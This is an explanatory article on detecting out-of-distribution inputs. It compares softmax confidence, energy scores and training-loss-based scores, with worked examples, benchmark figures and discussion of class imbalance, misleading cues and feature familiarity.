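# Training loss versus softmax confidence for detecting out-of-distribution data

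## What do out-of-distribution detectors measure?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs of a kind that was absent from a machine-learning model's training data. Inputs of the expected kind are called inliers, or in-distribution (ID) data, and the rest are outliers. Many detectors start from a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one class on a fixed list, and treat low confidence as a sign that the input may be OOD. Others compare how quickly the loss, the number that training reduces, falls for different examples. Under one common definition, the loss is the confidence score on another scale.

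Tumour diagnosis shows why out-of-distribution detectors are needed. Some hospitals classify tumours by DNA methylation, a pattern of chemical marks on the genome. The classifier can only answer with a tumour type from its reference data, whatever tissue it is given. In *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, Alom, Tran and colleagues (2026) gathered 33 clinical samples of tumours that lay outside the training data. The classifier gave a class probability above 0.9 to 11 of 27 samples on one version of the measuring chip and 3 of 6 on another. These counts don't give an error rate, because the team picked cases that a deployed model had already got wrong, but they do show that a classifier can confidently misdiagnose a disease it wasn't trained on.

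Researchers partly decide what counts as an outlier. For a skin-disease benchmark, *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) treats the 26 conditions with at least 100 cases each as inliers and the 199 rarer ones as outliers. A rare rash can look very much like a common one, which makes it a near outlier and harder to detect than a holiday photograph uploaded by mistake. A badly lit picture of eczema still shows eczema. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, calls a change like bad lighting covariate shift and the arrival of new classes semantic shift. Mainstream OOD detection concerns new classes, and a good classifier should cope with the bad lighting.

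### From logits to a confidence score

A detector has two parts. A scoring function turns each input into a single number, and a threshold turns the number into a verdict.

The best-known score comes straight from the classifier's output. For an input x and K known classes, the network produces K real numbers called logits, here written f_1 to f_K. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

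p(k | x) = exp(f_k) / [exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K)]

Suppose a classifier labels photographs as eczema, psoriasis or acne, and for one photograph it outputs the logits 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0. Dividing each by their sum, 58.3, gives probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The largest, 0.936, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed the MSP as a simple detection score in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. A detector that uses this score flags inputs with a low MSP and accepts the rest.

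The three probabilities add up to one over the known diseases, so none is left over for "something else". MSP measures how strongly the model favours one known class over the others. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that confidence scores measure uncertainty about which known label fits, while feature-based scores measure how far an input's internal representation lies from those of the training data. Neither measures whether the input belongs to the training distribution. In one of their demonstrations, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks had not needed to learn the features that separate dogs from cats. It represented dogs so much like cats that a standard feature distance told dogs from inliers barely better than chance.

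The objection seems right about what the number means, but the number can still be useful because a proxy can score most outliers below most inliers. Researchers have to test how often it does, and they mostly report the results with two metrics.

### FPR95 and AUROC

FPR95 is the share of outliers that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of inliers, so lower is better. For example, if 19 of 20 inliers have an MSP of 0.62 or more, the threshold is 0.62. If 3 of 10 outliers also reach 0.62, FPR95 is 30%. The name can mislead because the field treats inliers as the positive class, so a "false positive" is a missed outlier rather than a false alarm. The measure goes back at least to *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), whose method cut it from 34.7% to 4.3% in the headline comparison.

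AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen outlier gets a more outlying score than a randomly chosen inlier. Suppose three inliers have maximum softmax probabilities (MSPs) of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.70, and two outliers have 0.95 and 0.40, where a lower MSP counts as more outlying. The outlier at 0.40 falls below all three inliers, but the one at 0.95 falls below only the inlier at 0.99. Four of the six pairs are therefore in the right order, so AUROC is 0.67. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector reaches 1.

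Both metrics depend only on how the scores are ordered, so a score can be a poor probability and still a decent detector. Hendrycks and Gimpel showed pictures of scenes to a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of ten kinds of object and animal. The average MSP of these outliers was 72%, which is far too high if read as a probability, but the AUROC was still 0.95 because the inliers mostly scored higher.

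The metrics can also disagree about which detector is better. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) compared MSP with an energy score computed from the same logits without dividing by the softmax total. On images of textures, the energy score improved FPR95 from 59.3% to 52.8% but worsened AUROC from 0.885 to 0.852. In the tumour study of Alom and colleagues, with sarcomas as inliers and brain tumours as outliers, the best method and another differed modestly in AUROC (0.976 and 0.931) but widely in FPR95 (7% and 32%).

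Neither number depends on how common outliers are, but their usefulness in practice does. Suppose 1,000 samples contain 20 outliers. A detector with an FPR95 of 7% would catch about 19 of them, but it would also flag 49 of the 980 inliers, so more than two-thirds of its alarms would be false.

### A loss needs a target

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is −log p(target | x), the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. With natural logarithms, the same classifier gives the photograph from the earlier example a loss of 0.07 if its label is eczema, 3.07 if it is psoriasis and 4.07 if it is acne. Computing a per-sample loss therefore requires a target, but the inputs given to a detector have no labels. Researchers have to choose a target, which can be the input itself, the label the classifier predicts, or a label they assign.

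A loss that compares a model's output with its input doesn't need classes. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, and Kim and Kim (2026), in *What Drives the Inlier-Memorization Effect?*, use the squared distance between input and output as the loss. If the input is the pair (1.0, 0.0) and the output is (0.8, 0.1), the loss is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. *ODIM* (2023) takes its score from a generative model, which learns to assign a likelihood to data, after stopping its training early. These losses are proxies too. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that a perfect reconstruction shifted by one pixel still has a high error, and that some likelihood models give outliers higher likelihoods than inliers.

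Using the predicted label leads back to confidence. The predicted label is by definition the class with the largest probability, and that probability is the MSP. Substituting it into the cross-entropy formula gives

loss = −log(MSP)

In terms of logits, as a derivation by Liu and colleagues implies, this is the logarithm of the softmax total minus the largest logit: 4.07 − 4 = 0.07 for the photograph. The negative logarithm falls steadily as its argument rises, so it reverses the scale and leaves the order alone. The five inputs from the AUROC example show it:

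| Input | MSP | Loss against the predicted label |
|---|---|---|
| Inlier | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Outlier | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Inlier | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Inlier | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Outlier | 0.40 | 0.92 |

If loss and maximum softmax probability (MSP) come from the same model at the same moment, and the loss uses the predicted label as its target, then flagging every loss above 0.36 is the same rule as flagging every MSP below 0.70. Both scores have an AUROC of 0.67 and the same FPR95, so loss cannot beat confidence under these conditions.

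Training loss and maximum softmax probability (MSP) can rank examples differently when the loss target is not the model's predicted class. They can also do so when the model has trained on the examples being scored. MSP normally comes from a classifier whose training ended before the new inputs arrived. If training includes those inputs, each has some influence on the weights, and its loss over successive passes through the data shows how readily the model fitted it. Averaging each input's loss over those passes may not give the same ranking as MSP measured at any single point.

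In *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2024) use the predicted label as the target, but they compute their score from the gradient of the loss, which shows how to change the weights to reduce the loss. The gradient depends on the network's internal features as well as its output probabilities, so the identity with MSP does not apply to this score.

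*LoD* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds an extra class, number K+1, and deliberately labels every unlabelled example with it, although this label is correct for the outliers and wrong for the inliers. If, after some training, an outlier gets a probability of 0.8 for the extra class and an inlier gets 0.1, their losses are 0.22 and 2.30, so the inlier has the higher loss.

*EntropyStop* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the loss gap as the mean loss of the outliers minus the mean loss of the inliers. The gap is usually positive when the task is reconstruction, because models tend to fit the more numerous and more uniform inliers first, a tendency known as inlier priority. In the extra-class example, the gap is 0.22 − 2.30 = −2.08. A negative gap is no worse than a positive one, but it means that low losses indicate outliers.

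The gap is a difference of averages, so a few extreme values can strongly affect it. Suppose three inliers each have a loss of 0.2 and three outliers have losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.6. The gap is +0.4, but the outlier has the higher loss in only three of the nine outlier–inlier pairs. A detector that flags high losses would therefore have an AUROC of 0.33, which is worse than guessing.

### What data the detector has

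Which targets are possible, and whether a model can train on the examples it will judge, depends on the data at hand.

A developer who has only labelled inliers would naturally train a classifier and use its MSP. Outliers appear only once the system is in use. The developer can still set a threshold, because the 95% rule refers only to inliers, but cannot know how many outliers will pass it.

A classifier in use soon accumulates a second source of data: the inputs that people send it. These are an unlabelled mixture of inliers and outliers, which papers call wild data. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, combine such a mixture with the original labelled inliers and describe its distribution by a formula from robust statistics, the Huber contamination model:

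P_wild = (1 − π) P_in + π P_out

P_in is the distribution of inliers, P_out is the distribution of outliers, and π is the share of outliers in a mixture of the two, with 0 < π ≤ 1. In the skin-disease collection behind the benchmark of Roy and colleagues, for example, the 26 common conditions made up about 80% of cases, so a classifier for those conditions, used on the same stream of patients, would receive a mixture with π near 0.2.

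When π is known, the formula gives the share of outliers a detector accepts without requiring any labelled outliers. The share of the mixture that the detector accepts must equal (1 − π) times the share of inliers it accepts, plus π times the share of outliers it accepts. If π is 0.2 and the detector accepts 95% of inliers and 80% of the mixture, then 0.80 = 0.76 + 0.2 × FPR95, so FPR95 is 20%. Even when π is unknown, a detector that accepts less of the mixture while still accepting 95% of inliers must accept fewer outliers. Katz-Samuels and colleagues build their training objective on this relation.

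It assumes that the inliers in the mixture follow the same distribution as the labelled ones. A new camera in the clinic would violate this assumption. Experiments seldom test it, because researchers tend to build their mixtures from existing datasets. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease classifiers, made its wild data by adding general-purpose photographs from a standard outlier collection to held-out plant images. In such a set, the experimenter chooses π, and the inliers match the labelled data by construction.

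In the hardest setting, the data is a mixture of inliers and outliers with no labels. Yang and colleagues reserve the name outlier detection for this problem and define inliers as the majority of the observations. If there were labelled examples, they would define the inliers instead, even if inliers were rare in the mixture. Often the task is to clean the dataset itself, so the model trains on all the data it will later score. Huang and colleagues and Kim and Kim both work in this setting and use reconstruction as their main loss. Without known classes there is no classifier to take an MSP from, so a direct comparison of loss and confidence needs at least some labelled inliers.

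## Why is softmax confidence high on unfamiliar inputs?

Because the softmax leaves no probability for "something else", the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is low only if the classifier spreads its probability fairly evenly among the known classes. Nothing about an unfamiliar input guarantees that it will. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the exponential of the largest logit, f_max, shows what the MSP depends on:

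MSP = 1 / [exp(f_1 − f_max) + … + exp(f_K − f_max)]

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The photograph with logits 4, 1 and 0 for eczema, psoriasis and acne had an MSP of 0.936. If a photograph of a carpet gets the logits 1, −2 and −3, each is three lower, so the evidence for every disease is weaker. But the differences are the same, so the MSP is again 0.936. The MSP therefore doesn't measure whether any of the diseases fits.

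The MSP still depends on the scale of the logits. Doubling 4, 1 and 0 to 8, 2 and 0 also doubles the differences between them, and the MSP rises to 0.997. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* describes the softmax as normalising away absolute logit magnitude, which is slightly loose, because the softmax only cancels the effect of adding the same number to every logit.

Because softmax confidence measures relative fit, an inlier can get low confidence and an outlier can get high confidence. Li and colleagues give examples of both. Many photographs in ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 labelled categories, show several of the labelled objects at once, so a classifier reasonably splits its probability among them. Confidence scores separated these inliers from outliers with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Pictures of striped textures, which are outliers, got confidence as high as ordinary inliers did, and detection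 was close to chance.

Text classifiers have the same problem. Li and colleagues tested a language model that classifies whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Its accuracy was 96.3% on its own dataset, but its FPR95 was above 90% on two other sentence-pair datasets. One of these, SNLI, has the same three-way task, so its sentences are arguably a covariate shift that the model should accept. Covariate shift is a less plausible explanation for the result on the other, QNLI, which pairs questions with possible answers.

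### Confidence far from the training data

Many image classifiers use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that such networks become arbitrarily confident far from the data. For almost any input x, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) of αx tends to 1 as the number α grows.

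In the proof, the input αx moves outwards along a ray as α grows. Each ReLU is either on or off, and as long as none of them switches, every logit is an affine function of the input, meaning a weighted sum of the input's values plus a constant. A finite network has finitely many on–off patterns, and each pattern holds on a convex region of the input space, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. A ray that leaves a convex region therefore cannot return to it, so the ray crosses finitely many regions and stays in the last one.

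In that last region, the logit of class k is αs_k + a_k, where s_k is the slope along the ray and a_k is a constant. Whatever the constants are, the logit of the class with the largest slope eventually exceeds every other logit by a margin that grows linearly with α. Suppose the three logits are 0.3α, 0.1α + 2 and −0.2α + 1. At α = 10 they are 3, 3 and −1, and the MSP is 0.50. At α = 30 they are 9, 5 and −5, and the MSP is 0.98, rising to 0.9997 at α = 50.

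The theorem needs two conditions. Inputs must be able to grow without limit, and no region may give two classes identical weights, because their logits could then stay equal however large the input grew. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks the condition on weights. The only exceptions to "almost any" input are directions in which two classes happen to tie, and these have zero volume. The proof does not cover networks with smooth activation functions, which include most vision transformers.

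Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant, only postpones the rise in confidence to a larger α. A radial basis function network avoids the rise because each logit is a sum of bumps centred on the training examples. For an input far from all of them, every logit is near zero and each of the K classes gets a probability of about 1/K. The high confidence therefore comes partly from the ReLU network, which produces growing differences between the logits, and partly from the softmax, which turns those differences into a probability near 1 for one class.

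Hein and colleagues also tried the construction on real classifiers. They scaled up images of random noise until the MSP reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because most of the scaled images have pixels above the maximum brightness and so aren't valid. But when they forced the pixels back into the valid range, at least 98.7% of the noise images still had an MSP above 95% on each of four datasets.

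### Feature strength and familiarity

Few of the outliers a classifier encounters in use are scaled-up copies of other inputs. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, note that softmax confidence detects outliers better than the theorem suggests, with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.99 on common image benchmarks. They look for the reason in the network's last hidden layer, whose activations form a feature vector z.

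Leaving aside a small constant, the logit of class k is the length of that class's weight vector, times the length of z, times the cosine of the angle between the two. Pearce and colleagues interpret the length of z as the strength of the features that distinguish the known classes. The largest cosine measures familiarity, or how closely the combination of features resembles that of some known class. If the weight vectors have equal length and spread out evenly, and all the losing classes lie at the same angle to z, then with strength s and familiarity c

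MSP ≈ 1 / [1 + (K − 1) exp(−s(c + 1/(K − 1)))]

With three classes, a strength of 4 and a familiarity of 1 give an MSP of 0.995. Halving the strength lowers it to 0.909, halving the familiarity to 0.965, and halving both to 0.787.

Training tends to lower both quantities on outliers. A deep network learns to pass on the features that separate its classes and discard the rest. An image from outside those classes seldom contains those features at full strength or in the usual combinations. Pearce and colleagues tested this filtering on a classifier for 9-by-9-pixel black-and-white images of digits. They fed it more than 100 million random patterns, and the ones with the highest confidence all looked somewhat like digits.

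The even spread of the weight vectors also matters. The team froze a small network's final weights in various arrangements and trained the rest of the network on three kinds of digit. Every arrangement reached about 99.5% accuracy, but only the evenly spread frozen weights and the weights left free to train gave a high AUROC for telling the digits from pictures of clothing.

This account also explains why the usual illustration of overconfidence, a classifier of points in a plane whose confidence rises towards the edges of the picture, is misleading. With two input values there are hardly any features to extract, so no filtering can occur. The obvious way to make an outlier in a plane is to scale up a training point's coordinates, which in a ReLU network roughly scales up z and so raises the confidence. Scaling up the pixel values of a digit image only makes the digit brighter, and Pearce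 and colleagues question whether a brighter digit should count as an outlier.

They then estimated how much two causes contribute to the failures of softmax confidence. They trained a standard network on each of five image datasets in turn and used the other four as outliers. A softmax-based score had a mean AUROC of 0.884, which is 0.116 short of perfect. They attributed 0.042 of the shortfall to how the softmax treats features outside the training clusters, and 0.074 to feature overlap, where the network maps inliers and outliers to the same place.

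This split is rough because the 0.042 includes the effect of truly ambiguous inliers, and the 0.074 is what a density model of the features left unexplained, so a poor density model would inflate it. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet nearly eliminated both kinds of error, but the outliers in those tests were very different from the inliers, such as flowers for a classifier of satellite images.

Hein and colleagues' theorem covers inputs magnified without limit, and Pearce and colleagues' account covers unrelated pictures with ordinary pixel values that nobody has designed to fool the network. Pictures designed to fool the network can produce high confidence even with ordinary pixel values. Hein and colleagues started from smoothed noise images and searched for nearby images with high confidence, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. This raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's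 mean MSP from 0.825 to 1.000. The starting value is also hard to reconcile with the filtering account, because the same classifier had a lower mean MSP, 0.800, on photographs of house numbers.

Outliers that resemble the inliers are a separate difficulty. Hein and colleagues trained another CIFAR-10 classifier to have low confidence on noise and on the nearby images where its confidence was highest. Its AUROC rose from 0.850 to 0.981 against house numbers, but went from 0.856 to 0.852 against CIFAR-100, a dataset of other everyday objects and animals. Lowering confidence in empty parts of the input space did not improve detection of these near outliers, and the errors on them seem more likely to come from feature overlap.

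### What the energy score recovers

The carpet and the eczema photograph had the same MSP because the softmax removes the level that all the logits share. The energy score of Liu and colleagues keeps it:

E(x) = −log[exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K)]

Lower energy indicates an inlier. The logits 4, 1 and 0 give an energy of −4.07, and 1, −2 and −3 give −1.07, so energy separates two inputs that have the same MSP. Liu and colleagues show a real example from a CIFAR-10 classifier, where an inlier and a picture of a house number had MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

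It is less obvious whether the shared level should indicate familiarity. Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of the training examples, so energy is aligned with how probable an input is. But cross-entropy does not change when every logit rises by the same amount, so training never directly rewards a high shared level. It pushes the correct logit up and the others down, which increases the softmax total as a side effect. Energy may work mostly because it tracks the feature strength that Pearce and colleagues describe. In their idealised network, the logits always add up to zero, so two inputs with the same logit differences have the same energy. The carpet example is possible only because real networks depart from that ideal.

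Energy uses the same logits as MSP, so it depends on the same features. Li and colleagues point out that if the network represents a dog the same way it represents a cat, no function of the logits can separate them. Energy also has the same problem with magnified inputs. With the logits 0.3α, 0.1α + 2 and −0.2α + 1, the energy at α = 50 is about −15, and it keeps falling as the input moves further away. The energy would rise and expose an outlier whose MSP was close to 1 only if every slope along the ray were negative.

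Guaranteed low confidence far from the data requires a change to the model. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, combine an ordinary classifier with two density models. One, q_in, describes the inliers and the other, q_out, describes a broad collection of other images. In the version they tested, the probability of class k is

p(k | x) = [p_softmax(k | x) q_in(x) + q_out(x)/K] / [q_in(x) + q_out(x)]

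Suppose the ordinary softmax gives one of three classes a probability of 0.936. The combined probability is 0.930 where the density q_in is 99 times q_out, and 0.339 where q_out is 99 times q_in, close to the even split of 0.333. Both densities are sums of Gaussian bumps, and the guarantee requires every bump in q_out to be wider than any in q_in. Far enough from the data, q_out is therefore much larger than q_in, and confidence is close to an even split even if the classifier is a ReLU network. Meinke and Hein can calculate a sufficient distance. They can also bound the confidence over a whole neighbourhood of an input, so a search like the one that defeated the CIFAR-10 classifier cannot find a point there with confidence above the bound. Close to the training data, q_in is much larger than q_out and the output is nearly the ordinary softmax, so the guarantee offers little protection against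 outliers near the data.

### How confidence and energy scores now compare

In 2020, Liu and colleagues reported that energy cut the average FPR95 from 51% to 33% for a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on six sets of outliers. The improvement was less clear in AUROC, which rose by only 0.01 on average and fell from 0.919 to 0.910 on house numbers.

Recent comparisons of energy and MSP have produced conflicting results. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* found that energy outperformed MSP on plant diseases for the same trained network. *MARVEL* (2026), which presents a classifier for medical datasets with a few common classes and many rare ones, found that MSP outperformed energy on all three datasets.

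| Inliers | Source | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Liu and colleagues | 0.909 | 0.919 | 51% | 33% |
| Retinal images | *MARVEL* | 0.909 | 0.881 | 21% | 25% |
| Skin lesions | *MARVEL* | 0.852 | 0.830 | 31% | 34% |
| Bowel tissue | *MARVEL* | 0.917 | 0.851 | 41% | 74% |

*MARVEL* includes MSP in its proposed method, so its classifier may suit MSP better than an ordinary one would. Still, the medical results show that restoring the shared level of the logits doesn't always improve detection.

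A larger benchmark suggests that the classifier matters as much as the score. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) applied 21 detection scores to 56 versions of one ImageNet network, which shared an architecture but were trained differently. MSP ranked among the weaker scores on average. SCALE, which rescales the network's features and then typically computes an energy score, had the best average rank. But the pairing of network and score accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone. The kind of outlier accounted for 34%.

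SCALE's lead did not hold on a different architecture. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that, on a transformer trained on ImageNet, MSP had an average AUROC of 0.825 and SCALE had 0.711. ASH, a related method that also ranked near the top in Krumpl and colleagues' benchmark, scored 0.454, which is worse than guessing.

MSP was still far from the best score on the transformer, with an average FPR95 of 58% against 39% for the paper's new score. GEN, which uses more of the softmax probabilities, averaged 45%, so some of MSP's weakness comes from using only the largest one. MSP's results varied widely, with an FPR95 of 37% on iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals and 81% on a set of near outliers. Across 14 ImageNet models, Li and colleagues likewise found that MSP, energy and two similar scores accepted more than 60% of outliers on average at the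 usual threshold.

A more accurate classifier does not reliably fix this. In the benchmark of Krumpl and colleagues, detection improved as accuracy rose to about 76%, the standard network's accuracy, and then declined slightly. Some training recipes that raise accuracy also narrow the range of the largest logits, so inliers and outliers overlap more. The scores also depend on how the classifier learned its classes, which can be affected by class imbalance or misleading cues in the training data.

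Krumpl and colleagues also compared inliers that each network classified correctly with those it misclassified. MSP separated correctly classified inliers from outliers with an AUROC of 0.907, but this fell to 0.677 for misclassified inliers. A score based on distance to the nearest training examples fell much less, from 0.891 to 0.840. MSP was fairly good at separating correctly classified inliers from misclassified ones, with an AUROC of 0.848. This is useful for catching the classifier's mistakes, but it means that a detector relying on MSP will tend to reject difficult inliers along with outliers.

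## Which biases does a confidence score inherit?

The quirks of a classifier's labelled training set affect how confident it is on outliers. Some classes may have far more examples than others, and backgrounds may happen to correlate with labels. The network mainly keeps the features it needed to tell its own classes apart, and it may have had to memorise examples that look unlike the rest of their class.

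### Class frequency

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a class y given an input x is proportional to P(x | y), which measures how well the input fits the class, times P(y), which is how common the class is. Suppose the skin classifier trained on 80% eczema, 15% psoriasis and 5% acne, and it follows Bayes' rule exactly. If a photograph of a carpet fits all three diseases equally badly, the classifier's probabilities equal those shares, so the carpet gets a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 0.80. With balanced classes it would get 0.33. A photograph of acne that fits acne 16 times better than it fits either of the other diseases gets an MSP of only 0.46, so the detector would reject the acne before the carpet.

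Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution*, found both errors in three detectors trained on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class has 100 times as many examples as the rarest. The inliers that the detectors wrongly rejected tended to come from rare classes. The outliers that they wrongly accepted tended to be ones that the classifier assigned to common classes.

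Their framework, ImOOD, traces both errors to a single term. It first splits the probability of a known class into two factors, the classifier's softmax probability and the probability that the input is an inlier at all:

P(y | x) = P(y | x, in) × P(in | x)

It then asks what a detector would output if every class were equally common. Dividing each class's probability by its frequency, and adding up over the known classes, gives

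P_bal(in | x) = β(x) × P(in | x), where β(x) = Σ_y γ_y(x) P(y | x, in) / P(y)

The factor γ_y(x) is 1/K times the ratio of P(x | y) in balanced data to P(x | y) in the imbalanced data. With balanced classes, both γ_y(x) and P(y) equal 1/K, so β is 1 and there is no bias.

In the skin classifier example, γ is 1/3 throughout. A photograph of acne with softmax probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 for eczema, psoriasis and acne has a β of 5.6. An outlier with probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 has a β of 0.69. If the detector gives the two photographs inlier probabilities of 0.15 and 0.70, the balanced values are 0.84 and 0.48. With a threshold of 0.5, balancing therefore changes the acne photograph's classification from outlier to inlier and the outlier's from inlier to outlier.

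The formula is inexact because its proof assumes that the overall density of inputs stays the same when the class mix changes, which is not always true. As a result, the corrected "probability" can exceed 1. For the same acne photograph, an inlier probability of 0.30 would become 1.68. ImOOD therefore penalizes values above 1 and learns γ from the data. On the imbalanced CIFAR-10, a constant γ slightly lowered AUROC from 0.901 to 0.898, while a learned γ that varied with the input raised it to 0.922.

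ImOOD applies the correction during training. It adds an output to the classifier's network that learns to separate inliers from outliers, and the loss pushes scores higher for rare inliers and lower for outliers that resemble common classes. The table shows the effect of adding ImOOD to PASCL, an earlier method for imbalanced data.

| Imbalanced training set | Metric | MSP | PASCL | PASCL with ImOOD |
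|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 0.723 | 0.910 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-10 | FPR95 | 66% | 33% | 29% |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 0.610 | 0.733 | 0.742 |
| CIFAR-100 | FPR95 | 82% | 67% | 66% |
| ImageNet | AUROC | 0.538 | 0.680 | 0.747 |
| ImageNet | FPR95 | 90% | 88% | 74% |

Classification accuracy rose slightly in all three cases, so the main drawback is the extra data required. Both PASCL and ImOOD need a collection of known outliers to train on, which for ImageNet meant 517,711 images from 500 additional classes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the detector could still miss outliers unlike those in the collection. Replacing confidence with training loss would not necessarily help, because rare inliers can also have high losses.

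### Misleading cues

If most of the waterbirds in a training set are photographed over water, a classifier can get most of its answers right from the background, and it can then give an empty lake a high confidence score. Suppose there are two classes, and a typical bird and a matching background each add 2 to the gap between the logits. A waterbird over water has a gap of 4 and an MSP of 0.98, while an empty lake has a gap of 2 and an MSP of 0.88. A waterbird on land has a gap of 0, because the two cues cancel, and an MSP of 0.50, so a detector with a threshold between 0.50 and 0.88 would reject it as out-of-distribution but accept the empty lake.

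*Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (Regmi, 2026) compares more than 30 detection methods on outliers of this kind. An earlier version, *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection* (Regmi, 2024), explains how the datasets work. Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water, with a correlation of about 0.9 between bird and background in the training set. Its outliers are pictures of land and water without birds. The second dataset, CelebA, contains portraits labelled by whether the hair is grey. Grey hair has a correlation of about 0.8 with being male, and the outliers are bald men.

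At the usual threshold, MSP accepted 60% of the birdless backgrounds and 51% of ordinary outliers from five general image collections, so the misleading background seems to explain only part of its failure on Waterbirds. The comparison may understate the background's effect because one of the five collections consists of scenes, some of which presumably also show land or water.

The same study covers near outliers. One classifier learned 90 of 100 aircraft classes and another learned 150 of 196 car classes, with the remaining classes as outliers. These outliers share the known classes' main features as well as their backgrounds.

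Regmi's correction, ASCOOD, makes its own outliers from the training images. It computes how each pixel affects the logit of the correct class and selects the pixels with the largest effect, which should lie mostly on the bird. It then changes those pixels in the direction that raises the logit, far enough to make the bird unrecognisable, while leaving the background mostly intact. ASCOOD trains the classifier to label the original images correctly and to spread its probability evenly over the classes for the altered ones. This teaches it not to be confident based on the background alone. ASCOOD also rescales each feature vector to a fixed length, so the network can't become more confident just by making the vector longer.

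| Inliers | Outliers | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, ASCOOD | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, ASCOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Backgrounds without birds | 60% | 11% | 0.772 | 0.975 |
| CelebA | Bald men | 56% | 43% | 0.825 | 0.865 |
| Aircraft | Unseen aircraft classes | 64% | 48% | 0.805 | 0.898 |
| Cars | Unseen car classes | 58% | 41% | 0.871 | 0.919 |

ASCOOD also replaces MSP with other scores, so its training accounts for only part of these gains. On Waterbirds, the best score applied to a standard classifier reduced FPR95 to 32%, and ASCOOD reduced it to 11%. That further reduction is large and supports the idea that the background was misleading the classifier. The CelebA result is less informative about the mechanism because the altered images were made by adding random noise rather than by changing selected pixels.

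The direction of the pixel changes matters for near outliers. Both raising and lowering the correct logit destroy the object, but lowering it produces outliers that are easy for the classifier to identify, and FPR95 on the cars was 60%, compared with 41% when the logit was raised. Even when the logit was raised, the aircraft detector accepted 48% of unseen aircraft but under 1% of ordinary outliers.

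With ASCOOD, accuracy fell by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points on Waterbirds and CelebA and rose by more than one point on aircraft and cars. The method requires retraining the classifier. It trains on no outside images, but Regmi tuned its settings on a validation set of outliers. Training on real outliers from an unrelated source was less reliable. With photographs of cars as the training outliers, FPR95 fell to 33% on Waterbirds but rose to 100% on CelebA.

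### Familiar features

Removing a misleading background doesn't give a network features for describing a new object. Pearce and colleagues argued that softmax confidence works largely because outliers lack the features of the known classes. Under the stronger familiarity hypothesis, classifier-based detectors work mainly by detecting this absence and hardly respond to anything new in the image. If so, a partly hidden known object should look like an outlier, and detectors should miss an unknown object beside a known one.

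Researchers tested the hypothesis using the largest logit as the score. They trained one network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. On average, images of those classes strongly activated about ten features each, compared with about six for images of the other four classes. In a second experiment, they blurred the main object in photographs to find which features depended on it. Weaker activation of those features explained nearly all the variation in the scores of 857 photographs of unknown objects.

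Blurring also tested the prediction about hidden objects. The AUROC for telling known objects from unknown ones was 0.671 with sharp photographs, but only 0.540, barely better than chance, when only the known objects were blurred.

The researchers also predicted that a network would detect outliers better if it had to learn more features. They used ten CIFAR-100 classes as inliers and ten as outliers. Adding the other 80 classes to the training data raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886. This is weaker evidence for the hypothesis, because richer features should help under most accounts of how detectors work. Adding classes does offer a way to correct the bias, but it requires labelling examples from many more classes. The 80 classes also came from the same dataset as the outliers, so less closely related classes might help less.

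The problem is worst for near outliers, which have most of the familiar features. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (Lang, 2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for classifiers' tendency to confidently mistake such outliers for known classes.

### Shifts in age, date and brightness

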